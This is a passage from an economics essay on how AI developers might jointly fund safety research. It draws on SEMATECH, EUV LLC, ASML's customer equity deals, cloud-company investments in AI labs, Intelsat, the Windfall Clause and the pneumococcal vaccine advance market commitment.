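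The government paid for nearly half of it. The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding SEMATECH* capped public money at 50% of the research costs. By the end of 1991 the members had contributed $393 million and the Department $370 million, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal spending for Congress.)

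Each SEMATECH member owed 1% of its semiconductor sales in annual dues, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, *High-tech R&D subsidies*, 1996). A company with sales of $50 million therefore paid 2% of them, while one with sales of $3 billion paid 0.5%. SEMATECH defended this as fair because every member had one vote and the cap kept the largest from dominating. But the minimum discouraged small companies from joining. For GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), auditors interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had stayed out, and most said the main reason was that their companies were too small to afford the minimum.

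Companies that joined SEMATECH late also owed dues for every year since it started. SEMATECH wanted to stop companies from waiting to see whether it succeeded before paying, a form of free-riding that the simple model leaves out. By 1992 the board had agreed in principle to drop the rule, though no serious applicant had come forward to test it.

SEMATECH's members got early access to new machines in return for their dues. SEMATECH paid equipment makers to develop or improve machines, under contracts that let only members buy them for the first year. It also licensed its own knowledge only to members for two years, after which other American companies could use it for a nominal royalty.

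The one-year rule lasted until late 1991. Non-members had attacked it, and so had the equipment makers, who had to turn away customers. Japan alone bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991. American suppliers were also too weak to give up sales easily. GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990) reports that their share of the world market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto chips, had fallen from 71% in 1983 to 29% in 1988. Rescuing these suppliers was one of SEMATECH's main goals, but its contracts were keeping them from most of their customers.

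Under the new rule, members could order and receive machines first, but suppliers could sell to anyone, including the members' Japanese competitors, once a product was ready for the market. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members still had a lead of six to nine months.

Rockwell, a SEMATECH member, pointed out that American chip makers could catch up with Japan only if American equipment did. But equipment makers could compete only by selling to Japan as well, which took away much of the members' advantage. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, warned that SEMATECH would have a free-rider problem unless it gave members some specific competitive benefit.

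The six-developer model leaves out this cost because it assumes that the funders own the tool. If a separate company makes the tool, that company loses sales for as long as the lead lasts, and somebody has to compensate it. An AI testing start-up would be in the same position if its funders demanded a year of exclusive use. It would have to charge them more or do without the money it needs to improve the product.

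Priority access excludes other buyers less severely than a ban on sales. A factory can build only so many machines at a time, so filling one customer's order first delays the others, as happens with a scarce vaccine. But once a software testing tool works, its maker can supply a thousand customers as easily as six, so a funder gets a head start only if the maker deliberately holds the tool back from others.

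### What members kept after the rule changed

Members were paying for staff experience as well as machines. By March 1991, 212 of the 336 managers and technical staff in SEMATECH's operating divisions were on loan from member companies, typically for two years. GAO interviewed executives at seven members for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991), and five called these people the most effective way to bring new technology back to their companies. A non-member could buy the same machine a few months later, but would have found it harder to get the experience of engineers who had spent two years learning to run it.

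This know-how could be worth a lot. NCR told GAO it had adopted new technology 9 to 12 months sooner because of SEMATECH, a longer lead than the revised purchasing rule gave it. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. These are the members' own estimates, and they varied. Of the 13 companies that answered GAO's questions in 1992, six said they were at least breaking even overall, and two more said they had done so for the first time in 1991. LSI Logic and Harris said their returns were lower than expected. The other three gave no overall answer.

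LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they would leave SEMATECH, weeks after it loosened the one-year rule, and Harris followed a year later. The reason all three gave was that SEMATECH had drifted from developing better ways to make chips towards giving grants to equipment companies, not that their reward had shrunk. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had been more interested in raising their factories' output and cutting costs than in the next generation of machines.

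Even so, their complaint is related to exclusion. The original plan was to spend more than 80% of the budget in-house, where members' engineers would be the first to learn from the work. By 1991, about 48% was going to outside research, mostly through contracts with suppliers. These contracts produced better machines that anyone could buy, which reduced members' advantage over non-members independently of the change in the purchasing rule.

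In 1992 the ten outside companies said that they had benefited slightly at most. This is weak evidence that the exclusion had worked, because many projects were only just beginning to produce equipment and there had been little for outsiders to benefit from yet. Half of the ten thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's position at least moderately. Four companies said that information about the research or access to seminars and technical papers would help them most. GAO suggested that SEMATECH could offer a cheaper associate membership covering part of its programme.

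### Did members do more research?

Irwin and Klenow found that total research spending went down among companies that joined SEMATECH. It should have gone up if early access had persuaded them to pay for work that they would otherwise have left to others. The study compared the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, using financial data from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies, six of which had belonged to SEMATECH. It adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide conditions each year.

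Membership appeared to lower research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Taking 1.4 percent as typical, Irwin and Klenow calculated that members spent about $2.2 billion on research in 1991, instead of the $2.5 billion they would have spent otherwise. The saving of roughly $300 million a year is net of dues, which came to about $100 million for the whole consortium.

The study compared two explanations of why companies joined. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members bind themselves to fund research that also benefits rivals, so spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop paying separately for the same work, so spending falls. The results favoured the sharing hypothesis. The two hypotheses call for different rewards. If companies join for commitment, the subsidy and the one-year rule are necessary, because a company could otherwise leave others to pay. If they join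 to share, a minimum contribution is enough, because each member saves money by joining.

If 14 equal members split the cost, each pays about 7 cents of every dollar of joint research, or less than 4 cents if the government pays half. A company gains from joining as long as a dollar of joint research replaces more than that amount of its own research spending, even if the company isn't ahead of anyone. On this account, SEMATECH is much more like the testing platform than the contract-winning technique.

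The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found two sets of figures printed under each other's headings, and a drop of 1.04 percentage points that should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with more companies and data up to 1998, the estimates varied a lot and had very wide margins of error. They conclude that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat, but they don't put much weight on the number.

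They also doubt that a fall in spending could settle the question. Companies that jointly commit to research may still spend less if little of the knowledge would otherwise have leaked to rivals. Sharing can also raise spending. Suppose two companies each need the same three preliminary studies before starting their own projects, but neither project would be profitable if one company paid for all three studies. Neither company does anything. If they split the studies, both projects may become worthwhile, and each company spends money it would otherwise have kept. Cheap shared safety tests could similarly raise AI developers' spending by making it affordable to investigate the problems the tests turn up.

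The members' later behavior is more convincing than the regressions. After government funding ended in 1996, they contributed more than they had before, even though the one-year rule had been gone for about five years. SEMATECH, which had turned away a Japanese applicant in 1988, then let in foreign companies. By the time Flamm and Wang wrote, its successor, International SEMATECH, had 13 corporate members, five of them foreign. Together, the 13 accounted for a much larger share of world chip sales than the original group. Members may still have valued a shorter head start, but it's hard to believe that this was the main attraction, because a club that existed to give its members an edge over foreign rivals would have had no reason to admit them.

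A study of share prices by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, fits this reading. SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made chips and built products from them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The announcements did little for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, although an advantage over rival chip makers should have shown up in their share prices. Non-members also seemed to gain a little.

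SEMATECH is only partial evidence that early access works as a reward. Its experience suggests that companies will pay for research they can use, even alongside competitors, and that a head start can help get such a project going. But a generous subsidy was in place during the years when the head start was strongest, so it is unclear whether the companies would have joined for the head start alone.

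### EUV LLC and the wait for a machine

In March 1997 a smaller group of chip makers agreed to pay for research that was much further from use. The group, a joint company called EUV LLC, was led by Intel and included Motorola and AMD. It committed $250 million to three US Department of Energy laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, for work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. EUV light can print finer circuits, which fits more computing power onto a chip.

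According to *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report for Congress, the companies stepped in because they feared that budget cuts would end work on the technique. The laboratories had developed it in the late 1980s as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. The companies did not get a matching grant like SEMATECH's, because the law on cooperative research and development agreements lets a laboratory contribute staff, equipment and overheads but forbids it to give its industrial partner money.

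The companies negotiated with equipment makers over licences to build the machines. They were reportedly also promised priority access to the machines, though the terms are unclear. One equipment maker, Nikon of Japan, had half the world market for lithography machines, while American suppliers had less than a tenth. Critics objected that a foreign company would profit from technology that American taxpayers had paid to invent, and might use it to drive the American suppliers out of business. Supporters replied that the consortium was now paying for the work and was entitled to use the best manufacturer it could find.

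SEMATECH had run into much the same problem with its equipment makers. A funder that wants a good machine soon has reason to choose a strong manufacturer, but strong manufacturers have other customers and are reluctant to lose them. Three chip makers are also a small market for a machine so expensive to develop. The group could perhaps have insisted on exclusive use of the machines, but it might then have had to wait longer or pay far more.

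A Dutch company, ASML, brought the technology to market. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that American national laboratories pioneered the technique and that Intel largely funded it. Paying for the early research did not give the funders or their country control of the final product.

It had not produced a machine quickly either. In 2012, fifteen years after the agreement with the laboratories, Intel was still paying to speed up the development of EUV machines, this time through a deal that included a stake in ASML. A funder with the right to buy first gets no benefit from it until there is a product to buy. If a company discounts future benefits by 10% a year, a head start that begins in fifteen years is worth less than a quarter of the same head start today, before accounting for the chance that the technology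 fails or the company no longer needs it.

Intel did eventually install the first commercial machine of a later, more precise type, called High-NA EUV, in 2024. It has since shipped the first high-volume logic chip made with one, according to ASML. But the installation came 27 years after the original agreement and after a second round of investment, so it is hard to count it as a return on the $250 million.

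The same delay would weaken early access as a reward for exploratory AI safety research. A developer might well pay to finish a test that half works if it could then use it six months before its competitors. It has much less reason to pay for research that may take ten years to produce a new way of building safe systems, because it cannot know who its competitors will be by then or whether it will still be building the kind of model the research was meant for.

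## Profit shares as the funder's reward

A developer that cannot tell whether it will need a safety tool in ten years may still want a share of the tool's profits, because it can benefit without using the tool as long as somebody buys it. The funder also gains from sales to its rivals, so it has less reason than SEMATECH's members had to make a supplier turn customers away.

*Equity* is part-ownership of a company. Shareholders receive dividends if the company pays out its profits, and can sell their shares for more if investors come to expect higher profits. A *royalty* is a payment for the use of a particular invention, usually a fixed sum per copy or a percentage of its sales. A *revenue share* is a percentage of a company's sales before costs.

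Suppose a testing company sells $10 million of tests a year and spends $9 million on running them. A 10% revenue share pays $1 million, while 10% of the equity earns at most $100,000. If the company later replaces these tests with something that sells better, shareholders and the holder of the revenue share can gain, but a royalty on the old tests stops paying. The holder of a revenue share would also gain from sales made at a loss, while shareholders would lose money on them.

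### Selling the $12 million project

The same project costs $12 million and is useful to six developers. Three of them pay $4 million each and sell the results to the other three for $3 million each. The sales bring in $9 million, so each funder gets $3 million back and has a net cost of $1 million. If the funders give the results away, they get nothing back. Figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

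| What happens to the results | Total sales | Each funder receives | Each funder's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funders publish them for free | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Two outsiders buy them and one copies them | 6 | 2 | −2 |
| All three outsiders buy them | 9 | 3 | −1 |
| The outsiders buy them, and other businesses pay 6 in total | 15 | 5 | +1 |

A profit share therefore depends on exclusion just as early access does. The outsiders pay $3 million only because they cannot get the results any other way, and the funders lose money whenever one of them finds another way. Research that anyone can have for free earns nothing, so the funders' one-third share would be worth nothing. But a profit share excludes only those who won't pay the price, whereas exclusive access shuts out rivals even if they offer to pay.

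If a project costs C and its sales bring in R, each of m equal funders makes a profit of

(R − C)/m

The number of funders affects how much each one gains or loses, but not whether it gains. If R is larger than C, a bank or venture-capital fund could finance the research, and nobody would need to organise the developers. A profit share alone will not persuade anyone to fund the research when R is smaller than C. It can help a profitable project get funded if developers understand the research better than outside investors do, but it does not solve free-riding on research that cannot pay for itself.

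A profit share can still cover part of the cost. Sales of $9 million reduce each funder's net cost from $4 million to $1 million, so each needs only another $1 million of benefit from other sources. The testing platform in the earlier example is worth $2.5 million to each developer even when all six have it. Three funders could sell it to the others at that price, and each would get $2.5 million of use and $2.5 million of income for their $4 million. If they kept it to themselves, each would lose $0.3 million. They would do better to keep the contract-winning technique, because selling it would destroy most of its value. Developers are thus likely to sell tools that save them work but keep those that win them customers.

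Funders who want income may also set a price high enough to shut some developers out, like the profit-seeking owner in Norman's example.

### Why sharing profits weakens effort

Funders often supply engineers and know-how as well as money. Suppose the three funders split the sales equally, and each could spend an extra $1 million to send a better team of engineers, which would raise sales by $2 million. The venture as a whole would gain a net $1 million from each better team. But the funder that sends one gets only a third of the extra sales, about $0.67 million, so it loses $0.33 million. All three funders therefore keep their best engineers in-house.

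The economist Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no other way of splitting the money would fix this. His theorem covers teams in which the members can see the total output but not how hard each of them worked. Let sᵢ be the part of an extra dollar of output that goes to member i. That member weighs the full cost of its own effort against sᵢ of the benefit, so it does as much as it should only if sᵢ = 1. But if the team divides exactly what it produces, then

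s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

and the shares cannot all equal 1. Giving one member a larger share makes that member work harder and the others slack off.

Holmström's solution is for the team to hand its revenue to an outsider if it misses a target. With three good teams of engineers, sales in the example would rise from $9 million to $15 million. The funders could agree to take $5 million each if sales reach $15 million, and otherwise to give everything to a charity. A developer that saves $1 million by sending a weaker team would then lose $5 million. Holmström suggests that companies have outside owners partly because somebody has to be able to collect the money that the team forfeits.

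Such a contract would be hard to sustain. Sales can disappoint because of bad luck, and after a bad year all three funders would rather cancel the agreement than enforce it. The outsider would also profit from failure, so it should be someone who couldn't cause that failure. A simpler remedy is to write the contributions into the contract, which works for money and staff numbers but less well for staff quality.

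Competition between the members adds another problem. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, modelled companies that first spend money on research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. In their model, companies that share all their results but decide separately how much to spend make less technical progress and charge higher prices than if they had not cooperated. Each company knows that its research will cut its rivals' costs by as much as its own, so it gains no advantage by doing more and has a reason to wait for their results.

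The outcome reverses if the companies share everything and also set their research budgets together to maximise their combined profit. In most of the cases studied, this arrangement was the best for companies and customers combined. The model concerns cheaper production and fits AI safety only loosely, since a safer AI model is not necessarily cheaper to produce. Still, it is a warning to any venture that promises its members all the results and lets them decide what to contribute, as the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary exchange of jailbreaks does.

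### How three rivals funded ASML

ASML's customers committed fixed sums in advance. In July 2012, the EUV lithography that EUV LLC had helped to fund still wasn't ready for mass production. ASML (2012) invited its largest customers to buy up to 25% of the company and to pay for research over the next five years. Intel joined at once, and TSMC and Samsung followed within two months.

| Customer | Stake | Paid for shares | Paid for research |
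|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | about €2.5 billion | €829 million |
| TSMC | 5% | €838 million | about €275 million |
| Samsung | 3% | €503 million | €276 million |
| Total | 23% | €3.85 billion | €1.38 billion |

All the money for the shares went to ASML's other shareholders, as the company explained when Samsung signed (ASML, 2012). In return, ASML cancelled some of their shares to keep the total number the same. The research money was a separate contribution.

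Intel paid the average market price over the previous 20 trading days for its shares, and the others could not pay less. At that price the shares were a reward only if ASML became more valuable than the market already expected. The three customers together owned 23% of any increase, so the research would have had to add about €6 billion to ASML's value for them to recover the €1.38 billion they spent on it. That is more than a third of what the whole company was worth at Intel's price. Samsung, which paid as much for research as TSMC but bought a smaller stake, would have needed an increase of more than €9 billion. The shares alone were therefore a rather speculative reason to pay for the research. All three customers had a better reason, since they needed the machines, and Intel even committed to advance orders.

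Intel, TSMC and Samsung did not get exclusive use of the results. ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, promised that every chip maker could have them "with no restrictions", by which he meant that anyone could buy the machines. A chip maker that had paid nothing towards the research still had to pay ASML, and part of ASML's profit on the sale now belonged to the three funders. ASML's machines are also about as hard to copy as anything on the market, so a non-funder that wanted one had to buy it from ASML. Equity worked where SEMATECH's one-year rule had failed because the funders could let their supplier sell to everybody and collect some of the proceeds, instead of restricting its sales to protect their lead.

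The terms also stopped any one funder from using its stake against the others. Samsung, for example, would have had good reason to worry if Intel had controlled the company that made its most important machines. A Dutch foundation held the shares, which carried no votes except in extraordinary circumstances, and the customers could not sell them freely. For six years, no customer could hold a stake of more than 19.9%.

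Equity also had an advantage over a royalty because its value didn't depend on a single project. Intel directed €553 million, two-thirds of its research funding for ASML, to machines for a new, larger silicon wafer, 450 millimetres across. The industry lost interest, and ASML paused that work in 2013. A royalty on 450 mm machines would have paid Intel nothing. Intel's shares gave it a claim on everything ASML did, including EUV, which eventually succeeded and helped make ASML one of Europe's most valuable companies.

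A company that sells safety tests to AI developers could offer its customers a similar deal. Its bargaining position would be weaker than ASML's, because a frontier developer that dislikes the price can write its own tests, whereas no chip maker can build its own EUV machine.

### What cloud companies got for their money

The largest profit shares in AI belong to the cloud companies that finance AI developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, examines three such arrangements: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. By January 2025, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

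All three investors received equity or rights to profits, along with certain rights to share revenue, but none of them settled for money alone. The FTC's staff, who had seen internal documents, found that investors had also obtained various kinds of privileged access. Not every deal included all of them, and the report often withholds which company a term applied to:

- Several investors could use some of the developer's core technology, including models and training methods, and in certain cases could test it or sell it.
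- At least one agreement in effect stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the investor's cloud had it.
- At least one investor could see the outputs of its partner's models, and planned to train its own models on them.
- At least one partnership let the companies place engineers inside each other's teams. One company called these people "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

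At least one of the cloud companies saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough to compete. The access is worth something to an investor like that even if the shares never pay off.

The investors also reduced their risk by requiring the developers to spend much of the money on the investors' own cloud services. Anthropic, for example, committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. One investor noted in internal documents that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. No major investor in the study relied on a profit share alone, so the effect of a profit share is hard to isolate.

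Microsoft has since given up some of its exclusivity with OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, though they will still normally ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives the cap as $38 billion, citing The Information, and estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion.

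Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models and in return no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of the revenue from reselling them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The exclusive right had caused friction. In a memo described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI's head of revenue complained that the original terms had made it harder to reach business customers. Microsoft had also reportedly considered suing over OpenAI's $50 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

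Microsoft had reason to give way on exclusivity because it owned 27% of OpenAI, and every customer that OpenAI lost by staying off other clouds reduced the value of that stake. When a funder holds both exclusive access and a large profit share, the exclusivity reduces the value of the profit share, and the loss grows with the number of customers shut out. This doesn't show that Microsoft preferred the money, since OpenAI was by then in a strong bargaining position. Microsoft also kept early availability and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, which will outlast the revenue share by two years.

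Amazon's deal with Anthropic shows how much more valuable equity can be than a cut of sales. At the end of March 2026, Amazon's $8 billion investment was worth $74.2 billion on paper (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), citing Reuters calculations, reports that Amazon and Google together kept about $351 million in 2025 for selling Anthropic's models through their clouds, or 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. That cut is closer to a retailer's commission than to a reward for funding research.

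By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Further funding is conditional. Up to $20 billion of Amazon's commitment depended on commercial milestones when the companies announced it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Anthropic Expand Strategic Collaboration* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

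Investors put these sums into companies that sell AI models, not into shared safety research. Models are easy to withhold from anyone who doesn't pay. Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also indirectly finance the safety research those companies publish, but they earn nothing when a competitor uses it. Conditions based on revenue also give a developer more reason to work on what sells.

Voting rules can protect some of this unprofitable work. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, its strategic business partners mainly hold a class of shares that generally carries no votes. An investor without votes has little power to stop the company from giving research away. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. However, this arrangement funds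 public research only as a by-product, and the amount depends on the company's directors rather than on the research's total value to all developers.

### Intelsat's owners were its customers

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, used equity for a different purpose. A group of governments set it up in 1964, and each country's telephone authority or company put in capital. The American member, Comsat, began with a 61% share. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's ownership share was based on its share of use. Intelsat adjusted the stakes regularly, so a country that made more international calls by satellite had to buy a larger stake. Users paid charges, and owners received a return on their capital.

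If a member makes 20% of the calls and owns 20% of the network, a $10 million increase in Intelsat's total charges costs it $2 million more as a customer and earns it $2 million more as an owner. Members therefore had little reason to argue about the price or understate how much they valued the service, and a heavy user could not leave the investment to others. But the profit was hardly a reward, because each member was mostly paying it to itself. Members received a satellite network at cost, plus whatever they earned from customers that owned less than they used. This made them much more like the members of Buchanan's swimming club than like ASML's shareholders.

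Forethought, a research group, recommends Intelsat as a precedent for a joint international project to build AI that matches human abilities (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). It argues that Intelsat is in some ways a closer parallel than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because such AI would have mainly commercial uses. The proposal deals with building powerful AI and sharing control over it, rather than funding safety research, but the ownership rule could also apply to a shared testing service. A developer that ran 30% of the tests would own 30% of the service, and the operator could easily measure each developer's share of the tests.

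Intelsat's rule of matching ownership to use would not carry over to published findings, because nobody can count how often a developer uses an idea. Most of Intelsat's early owners were national telephone monopolies that did not compete for each other's customers, so they had no reason to want each other cut off. Members also had to consult Intelsat before using rival international satellites that might do it significant economic harm, which gave it some protection from competition. Private competitors arrived in the 1980s anyway, and Intelsat became an ordinary company in 2001. AI developers, by contrast, are already rivals and can build their own testing systems, so one that expected to use a shared system heavily might prefer to build its own rather than buy a third of the shared one.

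### The Windfall Clause rewards the public instead

A developer that signs the Windfall Clause, a proposal for sharing AI profits, promises to donate a large part of its profits to good causes if they ever become extremely large. This does not reward the funders of research and, if anything, leaves less for them, because a developer cannot promise the same profits to both funders and charity.

Its effect on safety comes from making victory less valuable. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, adapted an existing model of a race in which developers can move faster by taking less care. In the original model, when every developer knows the others' abilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is

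Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

Here Δ is how far the best developer is ahead of the second best, and e measures how bad a developer thinks it would be for a rival to win, from 0 (no worse than winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). A pledge to donate a fraction τ of the prize replaces e with the smaller number

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

where d is how bad a developer thinks it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, on the same scale.

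If Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.6, the winner has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster. If the developers pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well, so that d is 0.2, then e falls to about 0.33 and the chance rises to 90%. Losing is less painful because the winner keeps less and the losers approve of most of what happens to the rest. Priority access has the opposite effect on this part of the problem because it makes being ahead worth more.

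Bova and colleagues find that developers often do better with the Windfall Clause, and that they have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. But a developer that has pledged nothing also benefits from a safer race, so the clause has its own free-riding problem. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs. This would prevent free-riding, but a single refusal would stop the whole arrangement.

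## Advance market commitments

A claim on future profits is worth little if customers can bargain the profits away. Suppose a start-up could build a safety-testing tool for $12 million, and the tool would be worth $18 million to a group of governments and charities that want AI developers to use it. Once the start-up has spent the $12 million, it can't recover the money by refusing to sell, so the buyers can offer much less than the tool cost and still expect a deal. If the two sides split the $18 million equally, the start-up receives $9 million and loses $3 million. Because the start-up expects this loss, it doesn't build the tool, even though the tool is worth more than it would cost to build.

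Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments (AMCs) in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect poor countries. Drug companies expected to earn little from such vaccines, partly because the people who needed them had little money, and partly because governments and aid agencies would press for a price close to manufacturing cost as soon as a vaccine existed. Economists call this second obstacle a *hold-up problem*. An AMC deals with it by fixing the terms of sale before anyone pays for the research.

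### The terms of the contract

The sponsors of an AMC have to settle several things in advance:

- the technical standard that the product must meet;
- the subsidy that they will add to the price of each unit sold;
- a cap on the price after the subsidy runs out, so that the seller can't collect the subsidy and then charge more once users depend on the product;
- the size of the fund, which limits what the sponsors can lose and tells companies how much there is to win;
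- an independent judge of whether the product meets the standard, because sponsors who judged it themselves could threaten to reject a good product unless the seller cut its price.

Users normally pay a small part of the price themselves. A prize pays out as soon as a product satisfies the judges, whereas an AMC pays only if somebody also chooses to buy the product.

Unlike grant-makers, the sponsors don't have to guess which project will succeed, and they pay nothing if every project fails. But someone else must finance the work until the first sale, which could be years away. Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) therefore treats AMCs as a supplement to grants, not a replacement.

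### Paying for research and paying for factories

The same three economists built the first formal model of an AMC, in Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020). A company invests first and then bargains with a sponsor, which buys on behalf of the users. The company gets a share β of whatever the two sides gain by trading. Let π be what it would earn without an AMC, before subtracting the research cost R. If the sponsor puts a sum F into an account that can pay only for this product, the company's profit is

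π + βF − R

The sponsor can still refuse to buy, so the two sides bargain over the fund as well, and the company gets only a share of it. For the start-up, β is ½, π is $9 million and R is $12 million. The smallest fund that makes the tool worth building is (R − π)/β, or $6 million. The start-up gets half of that, and the sponsors get the other half back through a lower price. They pay $12 million in all for a tool worth $18 million.

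If the research is far from finished, the main question is whether the fund is large enough. Once a product is nearly finished, the company has already paid for most of the research and has to decide how big a factory to build, so the conditions on the money matter as much as the amount.

Suppose a sponsor would pay $10 for the first dose of a vaccine and $1 less for every extra 10 million doses a year. Each dose costs $1 to make, plus $3 for its share of the factory. A sponsor that owned the factory would produce 60 million doses a year, stopping when one more dose was worth the $4 it cost. But an independent company that splits the gains equally with the sponsor recovers only half of what its factory contributes, so it behaves as if the factory cost $6 a dose and stops at 30 million.

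| Arrangement | Doses a year | Sponsor's yearly benefit, after its costs |
|---|---|---|
| No AMC | 30 million | $112.5 million |
| A subsidy on each dose until the fund runs out | 30 million | less than $112.5 million |
| A share of the fund in proportion to the supply promised | 40 million | $120 million |
| Payment only if the company supplies 60 million | 60 million | $157.5 million |

The simple subsidy on each dose doesn't increase supply, because a company with a small factory still collects the whole fund eventually, with interest. Under the proportional rule, a company that promises less also forfeits part of the fund. The all-or-nothing contract does best, but the sponsor has to know the company's costs to write it. If only the company knows them, a low-cost producer can pretend to have high costs, and the sponsor must either overpay or settle for fewer doses. This is less of a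 problem when the product is years away, because the company doesn't know its costs yet either.

A distant product is harder to describe in a contract, though. Suppose the start-up could meet the letter of the standard with a useless tool that cost it nothing to build. The sponsors should turn it down, but their $6 million is stuck in the account and approving the sale is the only way to get any of it back. If they split the money, the start-up earns $3 million from the useless tool and only breaks even on the real one.

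In the model, even a tiny charge on users prevents this, because nobody will pay for a useless product. Kremer and colleagues call the charge a "kill switch". It works only if users decide for themselves and have no claim on the money in the account.

Copying software costs almost nothing, so an AMC for AI safety tools would mostly have to pay for research. A hosted testing service is an exception, since every customer takes up staff time and computing power.

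### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, the bacterium that most often causes severe pneumonia. The World Health Organization estimated that it was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and versions for poorer countries were close to completion, with companies already testing them in late-stage trials.

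The AMC opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines. According to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*, manufacturers had to promise ten years of supply at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company that promised 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the 200 million target, was entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. It received the money as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of its doses, so it earned $7 on those and at most $3.50 on the rest. Averaged over all ten years, the subsidy was about 75 cents a dose. An independent committee judged whether each vaccine met the standard, and the World Bank held the donors' money.

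This is the proportional rule from the table. A group of economists including Kremer, Levin and Snyder had recommended it instead of a simple subsidy on each dose.

Pfizer and GSK signed the first contracts in 2010. Supply to the eligible countries grew from 3 million doses that year to 150 million in 2017, according to the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). How much of this growth the AMC caused is disputed.

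The advance market commitment (AMC) doesn't seem to have sped up the invention of new vaccines. The evaluators found no evidence that it had when they interviewed manufacturers and compared vaccines in development before and after 2010. The one new vaccine to qualify, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived in 2020, five years later than planned. The AMC did encourage Pfizer and GSK to develop four-dose vials, which were cheaper to supply.

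The evidence that the AMC increased supply is stronger. Pfizer and GSK spent about $500 million on extra capacity, though they had planned at least some of this before the AMC began. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues calculate that 67 million fewer children would have received it if coverage had grown at the slower rotavirus pace.

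This comparison probably gives the AMC too much credit. The Gavi evaluation also found faster uptake than for rotavirus and two other vaccines, but it notes that demand might have been high anyway because pneumococcus kills so many children. Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine before the AMC existed. Few of the national officials who chose to introduce the vaccine had heard of the AMC, although its designers expected the promise of stable prices and supply to persuade them.

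There were also serious shortages. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, reports in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, delaying the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. It blames early demand forecasts that were too low. The final evaluation reports instead that forecasts were persistently too high and that manufacturers stopped trusting them. Either mistake is a problem for an AMC, which depends on companies believing that there will be demand.

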